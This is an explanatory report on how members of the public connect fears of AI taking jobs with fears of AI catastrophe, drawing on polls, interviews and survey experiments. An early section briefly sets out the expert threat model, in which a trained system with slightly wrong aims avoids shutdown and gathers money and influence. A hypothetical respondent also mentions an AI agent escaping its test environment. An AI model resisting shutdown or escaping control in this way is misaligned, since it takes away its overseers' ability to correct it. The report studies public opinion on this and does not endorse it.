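# How Non-Experts Connect Fears of AI Job Loss and AI Catastrophe

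## The two fears, and four ways they can be separate or joined

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that used to require a human mind, such as drafting a contract, reading an X-ray or driving a truck. Since ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass audience at the end of 2022, pollsters have repeatedly asked the public what it fears from AI. Two of the answers are that AI will take people's jobs and that it could end humanity.

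In US polls, majorities now express each of the two fears. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Gallup (2026), asking about US jobs over the next ten years, found 79%. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an Associated Press-NORC poll that asked the same people about both subjects. About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers.

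Surprisingly similar shares of Americans worry about AI taking jobs and about AI causing human extinction, even though most people who lose a job find another and extinction is permanent. Perhaps Americans hold two separate fears about the same technology. Perhaps they have a general unease about AI and say yes to whichever danger the pollster names. Or they may think one danger leads to the other, with machines first taking over work and then everything else. Anyone who hopes to turn worry about jobs into support for rules against catastrophe is assuming that one of these explanations is right, usually without saying which.

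### What each fear is about

Economic fear is worry that AI will destroy jobs, cut pay or make people's work worthless, whether for oneself or for society. People can worry about society's jobs without worrying about their own. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, well under half the share who expected fewer jobs in general. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, imagines "a train of self-driving trucks 24/7" on the interstate, replacing other drivers' jobs as well as his own.

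Economists usually start by dividing a job into tasks. A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payers, spots errors and reassures the owner at tax time, and software may take over the invoices long before it can reassure the owner. What happens to the bookkeeper then depends on how much of the job is left and whether cheaper bookkeeping leads firms to buy more of it. If one person with software can do the work of five and demand stays flat, four people lose their jobs. Pay can also fall without layoffs, because employers won't pay extra for a skill that software supplies cheaply. In the past, new kinds of work appeared as old ones disappeared. The more serious economic worry is that AI may learn the new tasks as fast as people can invent them.

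Catastrophe fear is worry that AI will kill very many people, end humanity or permanently escape human control. In the expert version, the trouble begins with training. Developers don't write a system's behaviour line by line but repeatedly adjust the system toward outputs that score well, and they can't yet reliably tell what aims it ends up with. If those aims are slightly wrong and the system is very good at planning, it would tend to avoid shutdown and to gather money, computers and influence, since these make almost any aim easier to reach. If it is also far more capable than its overseers, they may be unable to correct it. This account doesn't require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

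A second route to catastrophe is people using AI as a weapon. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

Many experts have rejected the loss-of-control account when surveyed. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 German adults and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany, to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years. The experts rated most of the developments as more likely than the public did. Two of the largest exceptions were the statements that AI will destroy humanity and that humans will no longer be able to control it, which the public rated as considerably more likely than the experts did. The answers date from early 2023, so they may be out of date.

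In the expert accounts, either danger could occur without the other. Perfectly obedient software could replace most office workers, and a system could escape a laboratory's control before it had replaced many workers. Both dangers arise from machines becoming more capable, but non-experts may or may not see that connection.

### Mental models, opinions and frames

A mental model is a person's working understanding of what a thing is, what it can do and what causes what. The explainer *What are mental models?* traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as forming a diagram in the mind and inspecting it, and to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a full theory of reasoning in 1983. He argued that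 people imagine a situation in which a set of sentences is true and draw a conclusion from it, rather than applying rules of logic to the sentences.

The theory matters for polling because people imagine so few situations at a time. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) describes an experiment in which members of the public drew conclusions from pairs of either-or statements about who was in which city. Just over 20% of the conclusions were right when the statements left two possibilities open, and fewer than 5% were right when they left five. The most common answers fitted only one of the possibilities. In another experiment, people were told that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets drank wine. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine, which doesn't follow. When the second statement was instead that some of the gourmets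 were Italian, hardly anyone concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italian. People looked for an alternative only when the first situation they imagined led to a silly conclusion.

If the same holds for AI, a respondent who hears "threaten human survival" probably pictures one scenario and answers based on it. Someone who finds that scenario believable has little reason to ask how it would come about. The theory also predicts that people take longer to infer events that come later in an imagined sequence. This is a weak reason to doubt that many respondents work out a long path from layoffs to extinction on their own, because logic puzzles are very different from politics and a film or speech can supply the whole path.

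Johnson-Laird's *Mental Models* came out in the same year as a collection with the same title, edited by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie contrast Johnson-Laird's general theory with the collection, whose chapters examine how people think about cause and effect in heat, electricity or falling objects. Research on public views of AI draws more on the collection's tradition, through a method for studying danger.

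*Risk Communication*, by Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, sets out that method. Researchers first draw experts' understanding of a hazard as an influence diagram, a chart with arrows from each factor to what it affects. They then interview ordinary people with open questions and compare the answers with the diagram. Next, they give a questionnaire to a larger sample to find out how common each belief is. They write and test a leaflet only after that. A mental model in this sense is the set of concepts with which a person can "understand and generate inferences about a hazardous process", a definition quoted in *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*.

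The interviews come before the questionnaire because survey questions necessarily give people information through their wording and often leave little room for their own ideas, according to *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a study of how non-experts understand the vocabulary of climate change. Its interviewers began by asking which three impacts of climate change worried people most, then followed up on the answers. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that people overestimate how well they understand one another, and more so when their backgrounds differ, so researchers can't simply guess the answers.

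The method works best where experts broadly agree on the diagram, which they don't for AI catastrophe. So a difference between a lay picture and an expert one doesn't prove that the lay picture is mistaken.

An opinion is a judgement, such as "AI is developing too fast", and people with quite different mental models can hold the same one. A frame is a way of presenting an issue to focus the audience on a particular danger, cause and remedy. When a company replaces its call centre with AI, a union might present this as an employer dumping loyal staff, with severance pay as the remedy. A safety campaigner might present it as one more institution handing its decisions to systems nobody can check. Either frame may evoke a mental model the listener already had or create a new one.

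Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on, which can differ widely from how worried they say they are. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Such rankings can also miss economic fear, since a voter who expects to lose work to AI may well name the economy instead.

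### Four senses of "separate"

The question of whether the two fears are separate is really four questions, and they need different evidence.

One way the fears can be joined is in meaning, when people don't tell the two dangers apart. English makes them easy to confuse, since "the machines are taking over" can describe a warehouse or the end of the world, and someone short of money could hear "human survival" as a matter of paying the rent. Evidence comes from letting people talk, or from having them sort descriptions of AI dangers into piles and explain the piles. If they give both dangers the same story, victims and remedy, the fears have merged in meaning. Survey ratings are only weak evidence of this, because people can dislike two things equally without confusing them. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Brauner's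 team grouped its scenarios by the ratings they received, and found a cluster of helpful systems and a cluster of autonomous, dominant ones. The public was much quicker than the experts to treat the autonomous cluster as a single severe threat. The researchers call for interviews to find out why people group certain threats together.

A separate question is whether the two fears are correlated, meaning that people who hold one are more likely to hold the other. Headline percentages are of very little help here. Suppose Quinnipiac's 73% and 70% had come from a single sample. The share giving both answers could be anything from 43% to 70%, and would be about 51% if the two answers were unrelated. The correlation could be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.93, on a scale from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). To narrow that range, researchers need both answers from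 each person.

Researchers who ask many questions can also use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which survey answers rise and fall together and so may share a source. For example, a survey might ask three questions about jobs and three about catastrophe. If a single attitude drives all six answers, every pair of questions should correlate about equally, at 0.6, say. If two unrelated attitudes drive them, questions on the same subject should correlate at 0.6 and questions on different subjects at about zero. Real surveys tend to fall in between. If questions on the same subject correlate at 0.6 and questions on different subjects at 0.4, that would suggest two distinct but closely related attitudes, with a correlation of about 0.67 between them (0.4 divided by 0.6).

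The shared source might be very general, though. Among the German adults in the study by Brauner and colleagues, those who rated AI as riskier also rated it as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64. An overall like or dislike of AI could explain this, and could also make job worries and extinction worries correlate among people who have never connected the two. A habit of agreeing with whatever the interviewer reads out could also make those worries correlate.

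The third sense is the causal story, or whether people think one danger leads to the other. Someone might believe that mass unemployment will bring collapse and war, or that a society that has handed all its work to machines can no longer switch them off. Others may blame the same greedy companies for both dangers, which joins the fears without making one danger the cause of the other. Researchers can ask people to spell out the steps, or ask whether they would worry less about extinction if the law protected every job. A person has to tell the dangers apart before linking them causally, so fears that have merged in the causal story must still be separate in meaning.

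Finally, the two fears may compete, so that more of one means less of the other. This is the idea behind the "finite pool of worry", a supposed limit on how much people can worry about at once, and the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of AI ending humanity draws concern away from harms AI does now. A positive correlation between the fears doesn't rule out competition, because anxious people may score higher on both even if each person's worry about jobs falls whenever extinction is in the news. To detect competition, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or deliberately change one fear and measure the effect on the other.

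### Three people with the same answers

Three hypothetical Americans tell a pollster that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they are very concerned it could threaten human survival.

Marlene keeps the books for a dental practice. She expects software to take over most of her work within five years. She also read about an AI agent that escaped its test environment, and she worries that a stronger one will escape for good. She sees these as two unrelated problems, like a recession and an earthquake.

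Curtis works in a warehouse. He thinks of self-checkouts, the robots on his shift and the films he grew up with as all part of "the machines are taking over". He dislikes the whole idea and has never needed to separate one worry from another. Bad news about any part of it makes him feel worse about all of it, and good news makes him feel better about all of it.

Anjali, a nurse, pictures job loss leading to catastrophe even though the machines do exactly what their owners order. Companies lay off millions of people, the unemployed riot, and a frightened government turns AI weapons on its own cities.

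A poll would count these three as identical. Yet they'd react differently to events, as their worry about human survival shows:

| | A law guarantees displaced workers their income | Engineers show that people can always switch AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Marlene | No change | Falls |
| Curtis | Falls | Falls |
| Anjali | Falls | Barely changes |

A better questionnaire would catch some of this. Quinnipiac's question about humans versus autonomous agents would separate Anjali from Marlene, though Curtis would have to pick a side when he doesn't really have one. Pollsters would also have to think of the right options in advance, and few would have come up with Anjali's riots.

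Researchers can imitate the table's columns with a randomised survey experiment. They might randomly assign half of 2,000 people to read an article about AI escaping human control and the other half to read about something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and temperament, so any sizeable difference in their answers comes from the article. If the article about AI also makes its readers more worried about jobs, that is spillover, a rise in one fear caused by information about the other. If it makes them less worried about jobs, the two fears compete.

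With groups of 1,000, a gap smaller than about four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The experiment also makes people read something they might have skipped at home, and usually measures the effect within minutes, so a real effect in the survey may be weaker or gone a month later. Finally, the result is an average, so if an article about layoffs alarms people like Anjali about human survival but distracts people like Marlene from it, the two changes can cancel out and the researchers may report no effect.

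## What people say about AI dangers in their own words

A pollster could tell Marlene, Curtis and Anjali apart by asking them to describe, in their own words, what worries them about AI. Several research teams have done something like this, with groups ranging from 60 students in Budapest to more than 80,000 users of a chatbot. In most of these studies, people mention jobs more often than machines escaping control. Very few of the people quoted say anything about how one would lead to the other.

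### Which danger comes to mind

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, recruited 330 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They matched the sample to the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants first described AI as they would to a friend. Then they received a black card for fears and a white card for hopes, rated each feeling from 0 to 10, and wrote down the reasons for it. They had no list of risks to choose from, and they saw the opinions of 100 influential people in AI, taken from a list in Time magazine, only after they had finished writing. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out ready-made text.

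The researchers then sorted the answers into themes. Reduced employment came up 144 times, far ahead of irresponsible use of AI (66) and misinformation (55). AI becoming uncontrollable came up 49 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times.

Participants mentioned jobs about three times as often as loss of control, or about twice as often if the consciousness answers are counted as loss of control. This is decent evidence that jobs come to mind more easily, but a weak measure of how strongly people feel, because a passing remark about layoffs counts as much as a lasting fear of extinction. Participants who mentioned an "uncontrollable" AI also did not necessarily mean a deadly one. Like headline poll percentages, the totals can't show whether the same people hold both fears.

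The rarer fear may be the more intense one. Among white participants, the most fearful tended to write about AI becoming uncontrollable, while those with more typical scores wrote about lost creativity and military uses. But the numbers are tiny, with 15 mentions of control in the most fearful group.

Later in the session, participants imagined themselves ten years in the future and chose, from pairs of options, what they wished society had spent money on. The researchers drew the 40 options from the influential people's hopes and fears. Keeping AI under human oversight finished third, "Prevent AI from destroying humanity" finished sixth, and none of the top ten was about job loss. By this point everyone had read the views of at least five influential people, and an option about saving humanity is hard to reject. Still, people can think of jobs first and believe that survival matters more.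 Moreira and colleagues' headline is that the public fears AI getting out of control, which fits the ranking much better than it fits what people wrote.

Harvard students showed a similar split. In *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) asked them for their biggest concerns about the technology's future. Job loss was the most common answer and extinction was one of the least common. But about 40% agreed with a sentence in the same survey calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Evidently, many students who took extinction seriously didn't bring it up themselves.

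Anthropic had its chatbot Claude interview 80,508 Claude users in December 2025. According to AI Native Landscape's summary, the average user raised 2.3 concerns, and jobs and the economy came up more than three times as often as existential risk. These figures are rough because everyone interviewed had already chosen to use AI, and Claude both asked the questions and sorted the answers.

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and asked people to explain in their own words how they rated AI's risks to society. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* reports that 57% rated the risks as high. Among that group, the most common reason was that AI erodes human abilities and connections (27%), followed by inaccurate information (18%) and loss of control (17%), while only 9% named job loss (New Space Economy, 2025).

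| Who answered | Job loss | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 330 US adults (Moreira and colleagues) | 144 mentions | 49 "uncontrollable", 19 "conscious" |
| 273 Harvard students (Hirabayashi and colleagues) | 44 answers | 9 "extinction" |
| 80,508 Claude users (AI Native Landscape) | 22.3% | 6.7% "existential risk" |
| US adults who see high risks (New Space Economy, from Pew) | 9% | 17% "loss of control" |

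Pew's question was different in ways that probably matter. Pew asked for the main reason, so someone who would have listed jobs among three fears might have left them out. It also asked about risks to society, which may have led people to think less about their own pay. And the 9% and 17% come only from people who already thought the risks were high. Whatever the explanation, Americans don't always think of jobs before control.

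People may also talk about the two dangers differently. The political consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 US adults answering questions aloud in March and April 2026 for *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). Asked how they felt about AI in general, those with mixed but worried feelings most often mentioned lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. A few said that even the people building AI don't seem to be in control of it. When Slingshot then told everyone about an AI executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear, respondents started talking about their own work and households, and these answers were among the most personal in the survey.

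Few people name AI when asked what could cause human extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause it within 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% asteroids or other cosmic events, and only 9% AI. In earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI when asked a similar question.

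When the polling company YouGov gave people a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, about 17% picked robots or AI. When Rethink Priorities asked an open question, AI's share was about half as high, even though nearly all its respondents gave three answers and YouGov's picked about two on average, which should have made the share higher. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction by AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or that they may think of it but feel silly writing it down. If many feel silly, open questions understate fear of catastrophe, and the three-to-one ratio in Moreira's study partly reflects embarrassment.

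The British 9% is not comparable to the 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. British respondents had three choices for the most likely causes of human extinction, and many of those choices went to climate change and nuclear war. Someone who worries about AI but considers it the fourth most likely cause would not have picked it.

### A tool, a brain or a robot

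The dangers people find believable probably depend on what they think AI is. In the warm-up to Moreira's study, the 330 descriptions of AI fell into four groups. The largest group, 132 people, described a system that analyses information and makes predictions, and 41 people described an assistant that saves time, so just over half described something like a tool. Another 81 described a human-like companion, and 76 described a disruptive force that changes jobs and society.

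Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. About 10% compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, 10% to a brain, 9% to a search engine and 8% to a robot, with some of the last group mentioning the Terminator. Only 57 people called AI a thief, usually of other people's writing and art, though one added that it was "created to steal jobs". Few answers were about danger, as you'd expect from a question about how AI works.

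During the study, metaphors that made AI sound human became 34% more common. They also became warmer, with more comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants. People who start to see AI as human-like may simply come to like it, although a human-like machine could have plans of its own, which might be a reason to fear a takeover.

How people describe AI also depends on the setting. In the two US surveys behind *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025), workers describing AI in the workplace emphasised efficiency and automation, while the general public connected AI with a range of everyday technologies. One person could easily hold both pictures. An accountant might think of invoice software when a pollster asks about jobs and of a film robot when the pollster then asks about human survival, without noticing that she is thinking of two different technologies.

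People can fear that AI will take jobs even if they see it as only a tool, like the power looms that put weavers out of work. The usual takeover story requires a machine with aims of its own, so someone who thinks of AI as an elaborate calculator could reasonably expect mass layoffs and consider a machine uprising absurd.

Some people do reason this way about extinction. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that asked 1,101 Americans, recruited through Prolific, whether they agreed with the statement and why. Researchers coded the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, allowing more than one theme per person.

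About 8.8% of those who disagreed thought AI would stay under human control. "AI will always rely on humans," wrote one. Another said it would "only do as programed", and a third couldn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer. A further 5% thought AI wasn't capable of causing such harm, often because it has no consciousness or emotions, and two people pointed out that it has no body. People who raised these objections seemed to have a different kind of AI in mind from the one in the expert account of catastrophe, which could resist shutdown without having feelings or being told to. At most about one in seven of the people who disagreed gave any of these reasons.

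A more common objection, made by 21.6%, was that AI wasn't a threat yet. One person complained that they couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down text messages reliably. These people were judging future AI by the AI on their phones, and they might accept every step of the takeover story if AI were more capable. Because the answers date from 2023, this objection is also the most likely to have changed since.

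The largest group, 36%, said that other problems were more important. "It's not nuclear war bad," as one put it. Many people compared AI with nuclear war, as the statement had prompted them to, while others brought up climate change on their own. Respondents younger than the median gave this kind of answer more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). People can think nuclear war is worse without having any particular picture of AI. A further 23.4% said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, many without explaining why, so it's hard to know what they imagined. Some of them still worried about people misusing AI, including one who thought governments would turn it on their own citizens.

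Only 2.9% dismissed the danger as science fiction. In the many comments Rethink Priorities quotes, nobody says extinction is a lesser problem than losing jobs. The sample was small and young, with a median age of 30, and the percentages aren't weighted to match the country's population. People may also have disliked the warning at first sight and come up with a reason afterward. But on this evidence, the belief that AI is a controllable tool explains only a small part of the resistance to talk of extinction.

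### Terminator before and after ChatGPT

Interviews let researchers ask follow-up questions, which they can't do when people write a sentence or two in an online form. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest for 30 to 60 minutes each. They interviewed 30 before ChatGPT's release, between October 2021 and April 2022, and a different 30 after it, between October 2024 and February 2025. None was taking a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they actually expected.

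The students' negative futures came largely from films. Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Many thought first of *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." About a third used a title as shorthand, and one described a distant negative future only as "Like the Matrix!"

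The students didn't expect these things to happen soon, if at all. Most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it enormously, and they typically placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. Their positive futures were much more familiar and duller, with smart houses and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that the students lacked stories about good futures more than they lacked hope. A vivid description of a takeover also doesn't prove that someone fears one, since a person who can recite the plot of *Terminator* might give it almost no chance of coming true.

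Joblessness became more prominent in the second round. In 2021–22 AI was still mostly hypothetical to the students, and several said they had used only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't count as real AI. By 2024–25 many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, job displacement and unfair decisions by machines. They were also less confident in human creativity. Students in the first round often assumed that AI couldn't produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. Hardly anyone assumed this in the second round, and some worried that AI was already starting to do artists' work.

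Takeover still came up in the second round, however. One student imagined a civil war of "humans against robots" in which the survivors live in small communities. Some students thought ChatGPT had made the films more believable, while others found the films sillier after using it. Perhaps job loss had become part of the future the students expected, while takeover remained the worst thing they could imagine. But the two rounds involved different groups of young Hungarians in one city, so some of the change may come from who took part.

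Students raised both dangers in the interviews, but there is little sign that they connected them. Vicsek and Pinter arrange their material by theme and don't say how many students raised both, or whether anyone went from one to the other. A student in 2024 came closest to connecting them. She feared that robots and AI would do everything for people "and we won't be useful anymore", and pictured everyone sitting at home as in *WALL-E*, the Pixar film about humans who drift through space while machines wait on them. In her version nobody has a job, but the machines still serve people and nobody has died.

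### Does "replacement" cover both the worker and the species?

People can use the word "replaced" both for a cashier who loses work to a machine and for what might happen to humanity if machines took its place. If they hear these as the same event on different scales, "being replaced" would connect the two fears in meaning.

People use the word "replace" when they talk about AI and work. A market researcher told Anthropic that "in the future AI may replace my work". One of the Harvard students worried about "How many people will be replaced by AI". Hirabayashi and colleagues classified that answer as a concern about job loss, probably correctly, though the same words could equally describe extinction.

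In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that participants in focus groups run by the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group that wants the public to demand action on AI, often talked about respect and about being replaceable. They conclude that worry about jobs is tied to people's sense of their own value and dignity, not only to salary. They add that respondents often worried about work even though US unemployment was only 4.2%, but this is weak evidence because people can dread a layoff that hasn't happened yet. The focus groups are better evidence, but Trippenbach and colleagues give few details about them and want campaigners to talk about jobs rather than extinction.

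If they are right about dignity, the worry could easily grow. A worker whom a company can replace with software learns that the company never needed her in particular. The student who thought of *WALL-E* applied the same idea to everyone. Pew's most common answer, that AI erodes human abilities and connections, is also partly about people becoming less necessary to one another. So a recognisable fear of uselessness can apply to one person or to all of humanity.

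Becoming useless is a different harm from being killed, and people's stories about job loss and AI takeover also have different culprits. One of Moreira's participants said companies would prefer AI to people because of "not needing to provide benefits like health insurance or time off". The culprit there is an employer cutting costs, whereas in the *Terminator* stories the machines attack on their own initiative. Trippenbach and colleagues found that focus-group participants rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which would not protect anyone from extinction.

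The published answers also don't contain a full chain from layoffs to the end of humanity. The longest chain in Moreira's study starts with companies choosing AI over employees and ends with poverty and social unrest, which matches the first half of Anjali's story. A Harvard student did connect automation to catastrophe, describing AI systems that take over AI research, become vastly more capable than humans and then take over the world. In that account, the researchers' unemployment plays no part in causing the catastrophe.

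The interviews therefore give only weak support for treating "replacement" as a single idea. The word fits fairly well when nobody needs a worker or a species any more, but badly when machines kill or overpower people. None of these researchers reports asking people what they meant by the word, so some may make a connection that the published quotations don't show. The longest interviews also largely miss the workers most likely to have thought about it, since they were with students aged 19 to 23, few of whom can have spent years in a job before losing it to a machine.

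## How the answer changes with the poll question

In an ordinary poll, unlike an open-ended survey, the pollster chooses which danger to mention, and the wording can make the same public look fairly calm or badly frightened. Jain reported in June 2026 that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Fear may have grown over the summer, but the gap would probably be large even if nobody had changed their mind.

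### Why 73% and 27% can both be right

The 27% comes from a survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, while Quinnipiac surveyed adults whether or not they were registered. Most American adults are registered, so this difference can't explain the 46-point gap.

The verbs in the questions matter more. Quinnipiac's release describes people as concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who sees a 1% chance of disaster can agree with that, as can someone who expects engineers to stop a dangerous system in time. The 27% includes only voters who thought humanity was likely to go extinct.

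An older question from the polling company YouGov falls between the two. It asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Like Quinnipiac's question, it measures concern, but about human extinction rather than a threat that people might survive. YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adult citizens in late June 2025, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned. That is 30 points below Quinnipiac's figure, though the 15 months between the polls may explain some of the difference.

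The other big difference is whether a poll asks about concern or probability. How much a danger should worry someone depends on both how likely it is and how bad it would be. A parent who thinks there is a 2% chance that a toy will choke her child would call the accident unlikely but still take the toy away. With extinction, even a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, not counting people who would have been born later. A person can therefore tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely and tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned without contradicting herself.

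If both results held at the same time, at least 46% of the public would be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely. That figure is the 73% who are concerned minus the 27% who think extinction likely, and it assumes that everyone who thinks extinction likely is also concerned. If some of them aren't, the share would be higher.

Pollsters also choose which answers to add together. A Politico poll asked people how large the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The London firm Public First conducted it online with 2,064 US adults on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. A journalist could accurately report that 17%, 37% or 63% of Americans fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the newspaper's headline used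 the 63%. The 37% figure is only ten points above The Argument's 27%, even though Public First ran its poll in a month full of warnings about AI.

The figure drops again when people weigh AI against other possible disasters. In mid-August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult US citizens to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 16% picked robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change and 26% for a pandemic. YouGov reported similar results elsewhere, with between 9% and 16% picking AI in each of the Western countries it surveyed. Only 9% of the British adults in Rethink Priorities' survey named AI when they were not given a list.

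| Poll | What people had to say to be counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 43% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% |
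| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
| The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Almost certain | 17% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |

These figures measure different things, and none is the true level of catastrophe fear. The 27% is the best guide to how many Americans expect AI to end humanity, while the 73% is a better guide to how many would listen to a warning. The 16% is a poor guide to either, because it depends on how people rank AI against other disasters.

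Another weakness of the concern questions is that they may partly measure how people feel about AI in general. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked how concerned people were about AI, without naming any danger. It found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned, including 38% who were very concerned. In September, when it asked specifically about human survival, 38% were again very concerned. One might expect far fewer people to be very concerned about the end of humanity than about AI as a whole. Perhaps the September warnings had made extinction the first thing people thought of, or perhaps many respondents reported a general unease about AI both times. The two polls had different respondents, so there is no way to tell.

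When YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology" in its question about the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, almost the same as the 43% for AI in June 2025. "A technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, so the figure should have been higher if people were adding up the dangers. They may have assumed the technology was AI, or they may have been answering from a general feeling that technology has gone too far.

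Some people also agree with both negative and positive statements about AI. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey of 2,519 people, 69.5% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. If everyone answered both questions, at least 21% agreed with both. The two views are consistent, but the overlap shows why agreeing with a frightening statement is weak evidence that someone is frightened.

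### Has fear of catastrophe grown?

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, because most surveys capture a single moment. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few on catastrophe that has been asked several times. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov asked were concerned. The figure was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, then 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June.

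Concern seems to have fallen after the first wave of publicity about ChatGPT and partly recovered in 2025. The ten-point fall is too big to be due to chance. The six-point rise is only just too big, since each of the later polls had a margin of error of about four points.

These polls don't show how much fear grew in 2026. Quinnipiac's March release reported no question about human survival, so there is no earlier figure from the same pollster to compare with September's 73%. The 43% and the 73% come from differently worded questions, so the gap between them isn't evidence that opinion changed. The September polls also came soon after prominent warnings about AI, and may have measured fear when it was unusually high.

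### Fewer jobs, by almost any wording

Answers to questions about the country's jobs vary much less from poll to poll. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI will lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in the US over the next 20 years. Of the 3,488 adults who answered on June 22–28, 71% said fewer and 5% said more. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults by phone on March 19–23, and 70% thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Between March 31 and April 2, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens about AI's effect on the total number of US jobs, and 64% expected a decrease. Gallup's figure, which covers the next ten years, is the highest at 79%.

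Some of the remaining spread comes from how easily people could avoid answering. YouGov and Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 18% and 14% chose, respectively. Quinnipiac's interviewers read out only the three substantive answers, and 5% declined to pick one. Among people who gave a definite answer, the share expecting fewer jobs was about 83% for Pew, 78% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac. This puts YouGov above Quinnipiac, the reverse of their order when all respondents are counted.

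"Fewer jobs" is also an easy prediction to agree with, because it covers everything from a 1% drop to mass unemployment. Agreeing with it doesn't show whether someone would mind the loss. The Annenberg Public Policy Center came closer to measuring worry in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by asking whether AI's effect on employment over the next ten years would be positive or negative. Of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July, 58% said negative and 12% said positive. In the Center's spring survey, only 38% had expected a negative effect on the economy as a whole, so some people seem to expect AI to be worse for workers than for output.

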